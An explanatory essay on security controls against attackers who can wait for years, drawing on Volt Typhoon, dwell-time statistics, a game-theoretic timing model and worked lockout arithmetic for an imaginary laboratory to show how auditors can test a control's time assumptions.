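# Security Controls Against Attackers Who Can Wait Indefinitely

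## What an attacker gains, and risks, by waiting

A security control is any measure that makes a computer system harder to misuse, such as a lockout after repeated wrong passwords, a firewall, an alarm on unusual logins or a rule that keys expire. Many work by slowing attackers down or catching those who hurry. These controls are effective against a thief who wants money this week, but can be poor protection against an attacker willing to wait a year.

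Security specialists call the attacker most likely to wait an advanced persistent threat, or APT. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an APT as an adversary with expertise and large resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to the defender's resistance, and maintains the level of interaction its aims require. The definition also covers an adversary that only wants to be in a position to act later. APTs often work for states. Above all, an APT needs a foothold, which is any access an intruder can keep and return to, such as a stolen password or a hidden program. Dwell time is the time from an intruder's first access until the intruder is discovered.

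Attackers can wait in two ways, which defeat different controls. One is to lie idle. According to Sansec's *Backdoor found in popular ecommerce components* (2025), attackers planted the same backdoor, a hidden way in, in 21 pieces of online-shop software. They began about six years before the backdoor was first seen in use, in April 2025, and by then an estimated 500 to 1,000 shops were running it. An unused backdoor produces no traffic or odd logins, so defenders can find it only by reading the code, not by monitoring behaviour.

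The other form is to act at a very low rate. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes password guessing through a network of hijacked routers. In about 80 percent of cases, the network made only one sign-in attempt per account per day, which looks just like a typing mistake by the account's owner. Earlier, Javed and Paxson's *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013) examined eight years of login records from a US national laboratory for shifts in the site-wide failure rate. It found coordinated guessing campaigns, the longest lasting about a month and a half, and a detector that judged each source separately would have missed them all. The paper's method would also have missed any campaign too slow to change the site-wide failure rate.

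### What waiting buys

The most obvious gain from waiting is more attempts, because a daily limit caps the rate of guessing but not the total. At one guess per account per day, an attacker can make 365 guesses a year, or 3,650 in ten years, against each account in parallel.

An attacker who waits also learns about the target. An intruder who can read internal documents and login records for a year learns who administers which machine and when, and what normal work looks like.

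An attacker who waits also benefits, without any effort, from changes in the world. Staff leave and their accounts stay open. Code-breaking improves, so an encrypted file copied today may become readable later. People keep finding flaws in software that seemed sound. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a count of more than 400 serious problems in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome over three years. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that exploitation starts on average seven days before the patch for a flaw exists. An intruder already inside can use a new flaw against machines that no outsider can reach.

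### How long intruders stay

Mandiant's investigations in 2025 had a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote technology jobs under false identities. According to Kutscher, criminals optimise for speed and spies for persistence. Among criminals, the median time between a break-in and the hand-over of access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also includes dwell times of more than a year, with an average of 393 days in cases that involved the BRICKSTORM backdoor.

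A median dwell time of 14 days should not reassure defenders, because it counts only the intrusions that someone has found. Suppose defenders find 60 of 100 intrusions, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and the other 40 stay hidden for years. The published median would be 14 days, and it would be the same if 400 intrusions had stayed hidden.

The way cases come to light also skews the median. Attackers themselves told the victim in 14 percent of investigations, and in 44 percent of ransomware cases, where they have to ask for payment. Those intrusions end when the criminal chooses, usually soon, which pulls the median down. Spies don't notify their victims. The median's rise from 11 to 14 days is ambiguous because it, too, depends on which intrusions come to light. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to the number of espionage and IT-worker cases, and Kutscher reads it as a likely sign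 of better evasion. But the median also rises when defenders get better at finding old intrusions, and the share of cases that organisations first detected themselves did rise, from 43 to 52 percent.

Survival analysis, a statistical method from medicine, is a partial remedy. It counts a case still open at the end of a study as having lasted at least that long. Voicu and Fouque, writing for the software company Elastic, recommend it for measuring how long firms take to patch flaws. They note that a median doesn't describe the long tail and that analysts often leave out unresolved cases. The method works poorly for intrusions because it needs a list of open cases, which firms have for unpatched flaws but not for undetected intruders.

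### Volt Typhoon

Individual cases reveal more about attackers' patience than the averages do, and the central one is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. The main public record is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and other partners, including agencies from four allied countries. The agencies had found the group in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They assessed with high confidence that it was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, rather than carrying out ordinary spying. In some of these networks, they saw indications that the group had kept its access for at least five years.

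The group typically studies an organisation's network layout, defences, user habits and the names of key administrators before it breaks in. It enters through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, obtains an administrator's password, and uses it to reach the domain controller, the server that controls who may log in. There it copies the database of all accounts and scrambled passwords. It probably cracks those passwords on its own machines, where wrong guesses don't lock accounts. From then on it uses valid accounts and the administrative tools already installed, selectively deletes log entries, and does very little besides studying the network further.

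The group returns for the database. At one victim it likely took copies from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it took two copies in nine months. CISA explains the repeated thefts as a way to keep a supply of current, valid accounts. Passwords change and people leave, so a stolen database becomes outdated. To keep its access for five years, the group therefore had to renew it, and each renewal meant a conspicuous act on a server that a defender can watch.

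CISA says more tentatively in the advisory that, in some instances, the group "may have abstained" from using stolen passwords outside normal working hours to avoid setting off alarms. This is an inference from the absence of such logins, but it fits with other evidence. In one incident, the group extracted records of successful logins from a domain controller, which would help an attacker copy the staff's routine.

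Attackers can move very slowly inside a network. At a water utility, the group took nine months to move through a file server, a domain controller and a management server to a machine next to the operational equipment. Saved connections on that machine potentially gave access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At another victim, the intruders took an administrator's browsing history, and about four months later they returned for the passwords saved in the same browser and the key that decrypts them. Sophos' *Chinese Cyberespionage Group BRONZE SILHOUETTE Targets US Government and Defense Organizations*, which uses another name for the group, describes a network that the group had probably entered in May 2021 and where responders began work in June 2022. The group had copied the account database there too.

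Volt Typhoon's campaign continued after it became public. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports findings by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. Since late 2023, Volt Typhoon has reached its victims through short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other devices, and it relied on them more after US authorities disrupted an earlier relay network in early 2024. It can build a new chain in under two minutes, and sessions last about four hours on average. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims and does not regard its observations as a full count. Blocking a relay does not remove the group's access to a victim's network, which lasts for years.

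Attackers outside China, including non-state groups, also wait. The Hacker News' *Hackers Hid Vasilek Backdoor in VMware Tools During 2-Year Russian Healthcare Intrusion* (2026) relays an investigation by the Russian security firm Solar into the Cyber Partisans, a Belarusian hacktivist group. Solar discovered the group in a Russian healthcare network in December 2025 and traced the first signs of the intrusion to early 2024. The Cyber Partisans have a record of destroying data, but they destroyed nothing here. Solar hypothesizes that the access was more useful for espionage and as a route into the many medical institutions connected to the victim. One of the group's hidden programs opened a tunnel only on Saturdays, from ten to eleven at night. A simple rule against new outbound connections at weekends might have exposed the Cyber Partisans, but it would not have caught an intruder who keeps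 to office hours, as CISA suspects Volt Typhoon does.

### The case that time favours the defender

*The 4th in the 5th*, an essay from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, argues that time favours the attacker before a break-in, because one weak system is enough, but favours the defender afterwards, who needs only one trace to uncover the whole intrusion. Anything the intruder does may leave that trace. Even doing nothing is risky, because security products come to recognise old tools and someone may find the intrusion by chance.

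Discovery also reduces the value of intelligence that a spy has already collected. A government that learns when the spy was in its network knows which secrets were exposed and can change its plans.

An attacker can lose access without being discovered. According to the essay, the usual threat to a long intrusion is routine change rather than the defender's security tools. The company might replace a server without copying the hidden program to the new one, or add monitoring to a network that had none. The intruder has no say in these changes, which are frequent over several years.

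Information also loses value over time. The essay's example is an economic spy who wants to build a better washing machine today and has little use for access that only becomes useful in ten years.

Much of this is right, and Volt Typhoon's repeated thefts of the same database support it. But the argument doesn't show how quickly waiting leads to exposure. Exposure may be inevitable in the long run, but five years was still long enough for the group to get where it wanted to be. The claim about a single trace also assumes that a defender who finds one foothold will find the others. Recorded Future itself acknowledges that an evicted attacker can break in again, and that the outcome depends on how good the two sides are. An intruder's risk also doesn't grow with time on a server that nobody searches, replaces or updates.

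### When waiting pays

Axelrod and Iliev put the gains and the risks into one model. An attacker holds a resource, for example an unknown software flaw, and each year faces some stakes, s. The attacker knows this year's stakes but only the odds of future ones. Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource still works next year if it stays unused. Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works after use. The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. The attacker picks a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it, with an average gain of G(T). The value of the resource, V, is then

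V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and S is half of P. If P is 0.1, the attacker should strike immediately, whatever the stakes. If P is 0.8, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3, and if P is 1, at least 4. Waiting is better when an unused resource lasts, when using it gives it away, and when high stakes are rare. A thief of card numbers, whose stakes hardly vary, should therefore act immediately, while a state preparing for a war that may never come should wait. This contrast agrees with the split in Mandiant's figures.

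A patient attacker, for whom a success in ten years is worth about as much as one today, has a w close to 1. If w and P are both exactly 1, the formula simplifies to G(T) ÷ (1 − S), which is largest at the highest threshold, so the attacker waits for a 6, which takes six years on average. If P drops to 0.8 while w stays at 1, the best threshold falls back to 3, the same as for the less patient attacker, because patience helps little when the attacker keeps losing access. The defender can't influence w but can lower P considerably by replacing keys and rebuilding machines.

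The direction of the model's results deserves more trust than its numbers. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the model relies on quantities that are hard to measure, and they offer an alternative with fewer of them. To estimate P, Axelrod and Iliev cite browser flaws, only about 3 to 5 percent of which were independently rediscovered in three years. That would put P near 1 for an unknown flaw, but a foothold in an active network probably doesn't last as long. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders against judging their own weakness by what happens in quiet years, because a capable attacker may be saving what it has for later. This warning does not depend on the exact values.

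No real attacker has unlimited patience, because budgets run out, governments change their priorities and secrets lose their value. Unlimited patience is a simplifying assumption for testing controls, much as cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design of a cipher. An attacker with unlimited time can also act quickly, so a control that stops this attacker also stops less patient ones with the same skills and resources. Designers therefore don't have to guess how long a particular group would wait. If the control fails, they can compare the time it took to fail with the number of years the protected asset will matter.

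## How to find the time assumption in a control

An auditor can make that comparison for one control at a time, in five steps:

1. Set the horizon, the length of time over which the control must hold, by how long the protected thing matters.
2. Write down what the control guarantees as a function of time.
3. Let time run to the horizon and work out the total.
4. Sort the control into one of four classes: delay control, lifetime budget, reset or fixed rule.
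5. For each delay control, name what must happen during the delay and who does it.

The numbers below come from an imaginary research laboratory with 5,000 staff accounts. When someone logs in, a server issues a small file called a token, signed with a secret key, that other machines accept as proof of identity. The laboratory has only one such key, so anyone with a copy can forge a login for any member of staff. Its most valuable possession is a 1-terabyte file that must stay secret for ten years. The file is on an isolated network, which has no direct connection to the internet and sits behind three layers of defence.

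### The horizon and the guarantee

The horizon here is ten years because the file's contents must stay secret that long, regardless of what the laboratory believes about its attackers. Anything that gives access to the file has the same horizon. A retired employee's password matters for as long as it can be used to reach the isolated network. If researchers add results in year four that must also stay secret for ten years, the horizon moves to year fourteen.

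Standards often state a guarantee as a rate. OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a widely used checklist for web software, allows at most 100 failed login attempts per hour on a single account. This is a sensible limit on a program that makes thousands of guesses a minute, but it allows 876,000 guesses over a year and 8.76 million over ten years. A contributor to a mailing list of InCommon (2013), a US network of universities that accept each other's logins, described the aim as a low probability of success over the lifetime of the credential. That wording includes a time period, so an auditor can test it directly.

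### The chance of at least one success

Some controls leave the attacker a small chance at each try. Call the chance p and the number of tries n, and suppose that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

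If p is 1 in 10,000 per day, the attacker has a 3.6 percent chance of success within a year (n = 365) and a 30.6 percent chance within ten years (n = 3,650). The chance reaches 50 percent after 19 years. To keep the ten-year risk below 1 percent, the laboratory would need p to be below about 1 in 363,000.

A reasonable limit on failed logins can still give an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of success every day. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a system to disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failures, and 100 guesses at a random six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But the guidelines also recommend resetting the count when the account's owner logs in. If the owner logs in every day, the attacker gets nearly 100 new guesses a day, and the ten-year risk is about 30 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the count never reset. The 30 percent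 figure assumes that the code changes each time, that the attacker can reach the code prompt (which often takes a password) and that nobody reacts to 99 failures a day.

The auditor must also note whether p applies to one account or to the whole laboratory. If each of the 5,000 accounts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised each day, the attacker has a 39 percent chance of getting into at least one on the first day and a 97 percent chance within a week. For the whole laboratory's daily risk to be 1 in 10,000, each account's daily risk would have to be about 1 in 50 million.

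Real tries are often not independent. As the InCommon contributor pointed out, typing the same wrong password twice doesn't improve the attacker's chances. An attacker who never repeats a guess does better than the formula predicts. If a password is one of 10,000 equally likely ones and never changes, 3,650 different guesses have a 36.5 percent chance of success, and 10,000 are certain to succeed. People choose some passwords more often than others, so an attacker who starts with the common ones has the best chances early on. With fingerprint and face readers, one person's repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts, because the reader compares much the same finger or face each time. NIST allows these readers to accept a wrong person once in 10,000 comparisons. At that rate, fifty strangers who each try once have about a 0.5 percent chance between them, and one stranger who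 tries fifty times has a lower chance.

An auditor who doesn't know how the tries depend on each other can still use n × p, which is always an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. In the ten-year example, the limit is 36.5 percent. At the other extreme, all the tries succeed or fail together, and the attacker's chance over ten years is the same as for a single try.

Dependence can hurt the defender as well. Suppose a yearly security test has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden flaw. Ten independent tests would find it with a probability of 97 percent. But if the testers use the same method each year, and that method never touches the server with the flaw, the probability after ten tests is zero. Three layers of defence that each fail with a probability of 1 in 100 all fail together once in a million times if they are independent, but about once in 100 if they run the same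 faulty software.

### Four classes of control

A delay control only makes an attack take longer. You can recognise one by doubling the time the attacker is assumed to have and checking whether the attacker gets further. An hourly limit on guesses is a delay control, because an attacker can make twice as many guesses in twenty years as in ten.

A lifetime budget caps the total an attacker can ever try or take, for example at 100 wrong codes. Doubling the time horizon doesn't raise the cap.

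Resets, such as replacing a key or rebuilding a machine from a clean copy, cancel an attacker's progress. The auditor should ask what the attacker would still have the day after a reset.

A fixed rule is a condition that must always hold and does not adapt to observed behaviour, such as "this file never changes". An act that breaks the rule on the first day still breaks it in year ten, however slowly the attacker has worked up to it.

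A few measures, such as keeping logs, fit none of the classes because they don't stop anyone. They only give information to people who might act on it, so they belong with the fifth step.

### What has to happen during the delay

A lock that takes ten minutes to break is useful if somebody comes within ten minutes. Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, made this idea into a set of formulas for computer networks. Let P be the protection time, for which a barrier holds (not persistence, as in Axelrod and Iliev's model), D the time until the defender detects the attack, and R the time from detection until the response stops it. The system is secure if

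P > D + R.

Schwartau illustrates this with a jewellery shop. The window breaks at once, so P is 0. The alarm detects the break in 1 second and the police take 2 minutes, which leaves the thieves 121 seconds to steal. This sum, D + R, is the exposure time. Schwartau advises treating P as 0 in computer networks too, because nobody knows how long their defences will hold. A network that takes 10 seconds to detect an attack and 9 minutes to respond has an exposure time of 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

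The jewel theft at the Louvre in October 2025 was a close race of this kind. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records the parliamentary testimony of Noël Corbin, whose inspectorate investigated the theft. The window alarm triggered within 2 seconds, but the glass held for only a few seconds, and the police first went to the wrong part of the museum because they didn't know where the thieves had entered. By Corbin's account, about 30 more seconds would have prevented the escape. The museum could have gained that time by seeing the thieves on camera before the break-in (D), installing stronger glass (P), or passing on the exact location (R).

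Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), training material from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, adds the stricter condition that delay counts only after detection. Suppose a thief must get through three doors in a row, each of which takes 30 minutes, and guards need 45 minutes to arrive. If the outer door has an alarm, the thief still has 90 minutes of work left when it sounds, and the guards arrive in time. If only the inner door has one, 30 minutes of work remain and the guards arrive too late. Sandia therefore recommends putting detection towards the perimeter and delay near the target. It also tells designers to assume that intruders will stay covert until someone detects them.

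Safe ratings make the time assumption explicit. The US testing company UL (2009) lists classes from TL-15, which resists tools for 15 minutes, to TXTL-60X6, which resists torches, explosives and tools for 60 minutes. According to *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004), 60 minutes is the highest rating available. GSA (2026), the US government's purchasing agency, rates its Class 5 containers for classified papers at 10 man-minutes against force, 30 man-minutes against covert entry and 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry. Blaze defines covert entry as entry that leaves traces only an expert inspection might find, and surreptitious entry as entry that leaves no traces.

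For Top Secret papers, *§ 2001.43 Storage* in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires one of three additions to the container: an inspection by a cleared employee every two hours, an alarm that brings staff within 15 minutes, or an approved lock and a location with several layers of protection. By the ratings alone, a 15-minute response would be too slow, since two people can use up 10 man-minutes in five minutes. But the ratings are deliberately generous to the attacker, and Blaze estimates that even a container rated at zero minutes may take an hour to open in the field. A forced entry also leaves obvious damage, so the owner learns that the secrets have been exposed.

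Both schemes fail when nothing triggers detection. In Schwartau's formula, D then has no limit, so no finite protection time is long enough. Even in the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated, the median dwell time was 122 days, which makes the exposure about four months instead of nine minutes.

The weak point of safes is surreptitious entry. Blaze notes that many attacks on locks can be spread over several sessions. If that works on a Class 5 container, forty half-hour visits would use up the 20 hours. The employee who inspects it every two hours would find it intact, unless the attacker was there at the time. The rules require a new combination when a container goes into service, when someone who knows the combination no longer needs access, and after a possible leak. An attacker whom nobody suspects would therefore lose progress only when staff turnover led to a new combination.

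Detection doesn't help either if nobody responds. Over the Easter weekend of 2015, thieves drilled a hole 50 centimetres deep into the vault of a safe-deposit company in Hatton Garden, London. *Met releases Hatton Garden vault raid photos* (Hoscik, 2015) reports that the police were told of an intruder alarm at 00:21 on the Friday and decided that it needed no response. Staff called the police on the Tuesday, so R was more than four days even though the alarm had worked. By then the thieves had been in the building twice and had opened 72 boxes (ITV News, *72 deposit boxes opened during Hatton Garden raid*, 2015).

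### The laboratory's controls

The table applies the procedure to ten controls that the laboratory might have. The settings are invented but ordinary.

| Control | Guarantee | By year ten | Class | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout for an hour after 10 wrong passwords | About 10 guesses an hour per account | 876,000 guesses per account | Delay control | Security staff investigate accounts with steady failures |
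| Cap of 100 wrong passwords, after which the owner must re-register in person | 100 guesses per registration | 100 guesses, plus 100 for each re-registration | Lifetime budget | The help desk checks identities and limits re-registrations |
| Download cap of 1 gigabyte a day on the secret file | 1 gigabyte a day | The whole file, after 1,000 days | Delay control | The file's owner reviews the running total |
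| Yearly replacement of the signing key | A stolen key works for at most a year | Ten keys, each open to theft | Reset, if the thief can't copy the new key | Administrators secure the key server before each replacement |
| Expiry of machines' identity certificates after 90 days | A stolen certificate works for at most 90 days | About 40 renewals | Reset, if renewal needs new proof of identity | Administrators approve or check renewals |
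| Alarm on unusual network traffic | An alarm after a sudden change | Possibly no alarm, if the attacker changes slowly | Delay control | Analysts compare traffic with records from years earlier |
| Three firewall layers | Only listed connections pass | More exceptions on the list and newly found flaws | Fixed rule for the list, delay control against flaws | Administrators remove exceptions and fix or rebuild firewalls |
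| Log retention for one year | Evidence of each event for a year | No records of the first nine years | None: information only | Analysts search the logs before deletion |
| Background check at hiring | No known problem on the day of hiring | Information that is ten years old | Delay control | The security office repeats the check |
| Annual penetration test, in which hired testers attack the network | A list of the flaws that the testers found | Ten lists | None: information only | Engineers repair the flaws and look for intruders who used them |

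A lifetime budget for wrong passwords could let an attacker permanently lock out legitimate users. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a NIST requirement, explains that most lockouts are temporary for this reason. An attacker could disable all 5,000 of the laboratory's accounts with 500,000 deliberate wrong guesses. The real owner of an account therefore needs a way to get back in that the attacker can't use.

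### Common errors

The most serious mistake is to count a control as a reset when the attacker's foothold survives it. Suppose an intruder has administrator rights on the server that holds the signing key. The laboratory replaces the key on schedule, and the intruder copies the new one the same afternoon. Volt Typhoon's repeated thefts of account databases followed this pattern, since the group could return for current passwords. An auditor can list everything an intruder might hold and cross out only what the reset cancels. Changing a password cancels the stolen one but doesn't remove a hidden program that can record its replacement. Rebuilding the machine removes that program, but the intruder can use the still-valid stolen password to install it again. The laboratory has to do both, in an order that prevents the intruder from using one to regain the other.

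A reset can also work as designed and still cancel very little of an attacker's progress. An attacker who makes one new guess a day at the laboratory's password, which has 10,000 equally likely values, has a 36.5 percent chance of success over ten years if the password never changes. If the laboratory picks a new random password every year, the chance falls only to about 31 percent, because the attacker loses only a list of wrong guesses. Resets are much more effective against progress that accumulates, such as a half-finished route through a network.

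Auditors can go wrong in the fifth step by accepting a department's name as an answer. "Security monitors the alarms" does not specify who looks at an alarm at midnight on a public holiday, or what that person may do without asking. *‘Systems failure’ in Hatton Garden raid* (Allen, 2015) reports that both the police and the keyholders knew about the alarm at Hatton Garden. The police later admitted that they had not followed their own procedures for alarm companies.

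### When delay still works

If an attacker can wait for any length of time, it may seem that delay controls are useless. This is wrong in two situations.

A control that only delays an attacker can be adequate if the asset loses its value first. If the laboratory lowers its download cap to 100 megabytes a day, copying the whole one-terabyte file takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years, but the secret expires after ten years. The cap has to cover all accounts together, because 5,000 accounts each allowed 100 megabytes a day could take the file in two days. Even with a shared cap, the attacker would have 365 gigabytes by year ten, more than a third of the file, so the cap is adequate for a file that is useless until complete but not for a collection of documents that are each worth stealing.

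The other is that someone acts in the interval. With the cap of 1 gigabyte a day, an intruder needs 1,000 days to copy the whole file. If the owner compares the total that has left the server each month with the total that staff needed, the first review comes when about 3 percent of the file has been copied. This works only if the owner can tell the intruder's copying from ordinary use. If the laboratory also removes every foothold twice a year, the intruder has to break in again about five times to finish, and each break-in is another chance of discovery. The intruder keeps whatever has already been copied, however, so the reviews have to start early.

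Where neither condition holds, the laboratory should set the protection time to zero, as Schwartau does with networks. It can keep the control against attackers in a hurry, but it needs a lifetime budget, a reset or a fixed rule against attackers who can wait.

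## Rate limits and the total they allow

A login system that limits guessing has to count failures. Its designer decides which failures to count, when to reset the count to zero and what happens at the limit. These choices determine how many guesses an attacker gets in ten years. Designers of limits on outgoing data face similar choices.

### How login limits count failures

Throttling makes a user wait after a failed login. A lockout refuses further attempts for a set time or until an administrator intervenes. The NIST requirement, as reproduced by CSF Tools, lets each organisation choose how many consecutive failures trigger the response and the period in which they must occur. If an organisation locks an account after five failures in 15 minutes, an attacker who makes only four attempts in any 15 minutes never triggers the lockout and gets 384 guesses a day, or about 1.4 million in ten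 years.

A delay that keeps growing is much stricter. The InCommon contributor accepted exponential delay as a form of throttling. If the wait starts at one second and doubles after every failure, an attacker gets 29 guesses in ten years and 30 in twenty. This is technically a delay control, but in practice it works like a lifetime budget. However, the account's owner faces the same wait, which exceeds four years after the 28th failure. Real systems therefore cap the wait, often at an hour or less, and a one-hour wait allows 87,600 guesses in ten years.

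Many systems count failures by internet address instead of by account. This stops a single machine that tries thousands of passwords, but not an attacker who controls many machines. *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits*, a blog post by the security company Casco, cites an attack that made 107.9 million login attempts from 91.3 million addresses, fewer than 1.2 attempts per address. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a slower network of hijacked machines that guessed passwords on Linux servers and kept breaking into them for several years. In one campaign Hansteen recorded in 2010, 5,568 machines made 23,009 attempts over 56 days, about four each. A limit per address can't be that low without blocking people who have forgotten a password.

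### The limit of 100 failures

The current NIST guideline, SP 800-63B-4 (July 2025), limits each login method on an account, such as a code generator, to 100 consecutive failures. If this limit disables a method, the owner must register it again before using it. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance that an attacker guesses a six-digit code and the number of people who would need help recovering their accounts.

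Under the guideline, neither requesting a new code by text message nor logging in at a lower level of assurance may reset the count of failed attempts. An attacker who knows only the password therefore can't clear the count by logging in somewhere that requires nothing else. But the guideline also recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in, which still clears the attacker's failures.

Suppose an attacker has the passwords of all 5,000 staff at the laboratory, perhaps from a stolen account database of the kind Volt Typhoon collected, so only a six-digit code protects each account. The attacker tries ten codes per account per day, and nobody notices. If the owner logs in every working day, the count of failed codes never goes above about 10 during the week or 30 over a weekend. A ten-day holiday would let the count reach 100, which disables the code generator. If the attacker tried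 only one code a day, the owner would have to be away for 100 days before that happened.

An attacker who makes ten guesses a day on each of 5,000 accounts makes 50,000 guesses a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 5 percent on the first day and reaches 63 percent within 20 days, after a million guesses. At one guess per account per day, the attacker takes 200 days to make a million guesses and reach 63 percent.

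| Wrong codes per account per day | Time until the chance of a success reaches 63% | Expected successes in ten years | Ten-year chance for one particular account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 days | About 1,800 | 30% |
| 10 | 20 days | About 180 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 200 days | About 18 | 0.36% |

The last column looks reassuring, but the attacker needs only one of the 5,000 accounts.

The real risk may be higher. NIST lets a server allow for some drift in a code generator's clock, so the server may accept several codes at once. If it accepts three, the 20 days shrink to about a week. On the other hand, a wrong code after a correct password is unusual, because it means that either the owner has mistyped or somebody else knows the password. Assuming that nobody notices 50,000 of these a day therefore favors the attacker, though less so if the laboratory records only failed passwords or if each alarm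 covers only one account.

Real attackers work this slowly. Those using the hijacked-router network that Microsoft described in 2024 usually made one sign-in attempt per account per day. This is password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. OWASP's limit of 100 failures an hour would allow 2,400 a day. These attackers were guessing passwords, but Casco describes others who got around per-address limits and found a login code by brute force.

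### Counting failures across the site

One wrong password on each of 5,000 accounts looks harmless on any single account, but 5,000 extra failures in a day are conspicuous when added up. Javed and Paxson tested this idea on login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had about 4,000 employees and visitors. The records covered 12.9 million login attempts on 2,243 servers from January 2005 to December 2012. The researchers first removed 7,476 obvious attackers, machines that had failed at least 20 times within an hour on a single server without ever succeeding.

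They then put the remaining password logins into consecutive groups of 100, regardless of account or source, and counted the failures in each group. Groups of equal size are easier to compare than equal periods of time, because two failures among four logins on a quiet night mean much less than 25 among 50. A normal group had about seven failures. The detector added up the excess failures over successive groups, so a small rise could trigger an alarm if it lasted. The researchers set it to detect ten extra failures per 100 logins, which took about five groups, or one day at this site. They expected about two false alarms a year.

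Over the eight years, the detector reported 99 coordinated attacks, nine of them false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns, and the detector linked 9,306 machines to the attacks. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently missed one of them. In another campaign, 88 machines tried only six usernames, all of which existed at the laboratory. These machines had not appeared at any of the four other sites the researchers checked, so the attacker had probably chosen the laboratory deliberately.

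Javed and Paxson estimate that an attacker could make an average of 45 guesses a day across the whole site without triggering the detector. If the imaginary laboratory had an equally sensitive detector, an attacker who stayed just below its threshold could make about 164,000 guesses in ten years. The chance of at least one correct six-digit code would be 15 percent, compared with near certainty at one guess per account per day. The detector would greatly reduce the risk, but it would still limit only the number of guesses per day.

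An analyst also cannot simply compare the ten-year total with a normal one. At Berkeley, about 35 legitimate logins failed on an average day, which would make about 128,000 failures in ten years. The normal failure rate also apparently fell from 2005 to 2008 and rose again in 2009, and changes of this size could mask a slow attack. The laboratory should separately count wrong codes that follow correct passwords, because these are less common and an attack would be easier to detect among them.

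Counting reveals that an attack is under way, but not which machines are responsible. Javed and Paxson looked for machines that had tried the same servers or usernames, and they did part of this by hand. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, suggest that defenders try to recognise the attacker's software, because an attacker who spreads the guessing over many machines will probably run the same software on all of them.

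### Lifetime budgets and longer secrets

The most direct remedy is to add a second counter that does not reset when the owner logs in. The ordinary counter can still reset, but the second disables the code generator after 100 wrong codes in total. NIST already combines a delay with a cap for fingerprint and face readers. After five consecutive failures, a basic reader must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, and after 50 it must stop accepting fingerprints or faces.

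However, a budget per account still allows many guesses across the whole site. With 100 wrong codes allowed on each of 5,000 accounts, the attacker gets 500,000 guesses and a 39 percent chance of at least one success. To keep the risk for the whole site below 1 percent, the laboratory would have to cap wrong codes across all accounts at about 10,000. But if each member of staff mistypes one code a month, the staff alone would enter 60,000 wrong codes a year and reach that cap in two months.

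Adding two digits to the code solves most of this problem. With eight digits, 500,000 guesses have only a 0.5 percent chance of success, and the site-wide budget for a 1 percent risk rises to about a million. The staff's own mistakes would total 600,000 over ten years, which is within that budget. Each owner would still reach the personal limit of 100 after about eight years, so the help desk would have to re-register about 600 people a year. Each re-registration gives the attacker another 100 guesses, so the laboratory needs the site-wide budget as well as the personal limits.

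The laboratory could also let the owner help with the checking by showing, at each login, how many wrong codes the system has received since the previous login. An owner who sees that 10 wrong codes were entered overnight knows that somebody else has the password. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on people reading the message, and they can easily mistake a single wrong code for their own error.

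If a secret is long enough, the system doesn't need to count guesses. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, requires limits on guessing for one-time codes shorter than 64 bits. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an attacker making 50,000 guesses a day for ten years would have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of success. But a 64-bit code takes 20 decimal digits to write out, which few people would type at every login, so a device has to store the secret and send it.

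Passwords that people choose are harder to protect because an attacker tries the popular ones first. NIST requires at least 15 characters when the password is the only protection, and it requires services to reject any password on a list of common or leaked ones. The list should cover the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit on attempts. NIST adds that a very long list adds little protection, because throttling already limits guessing.

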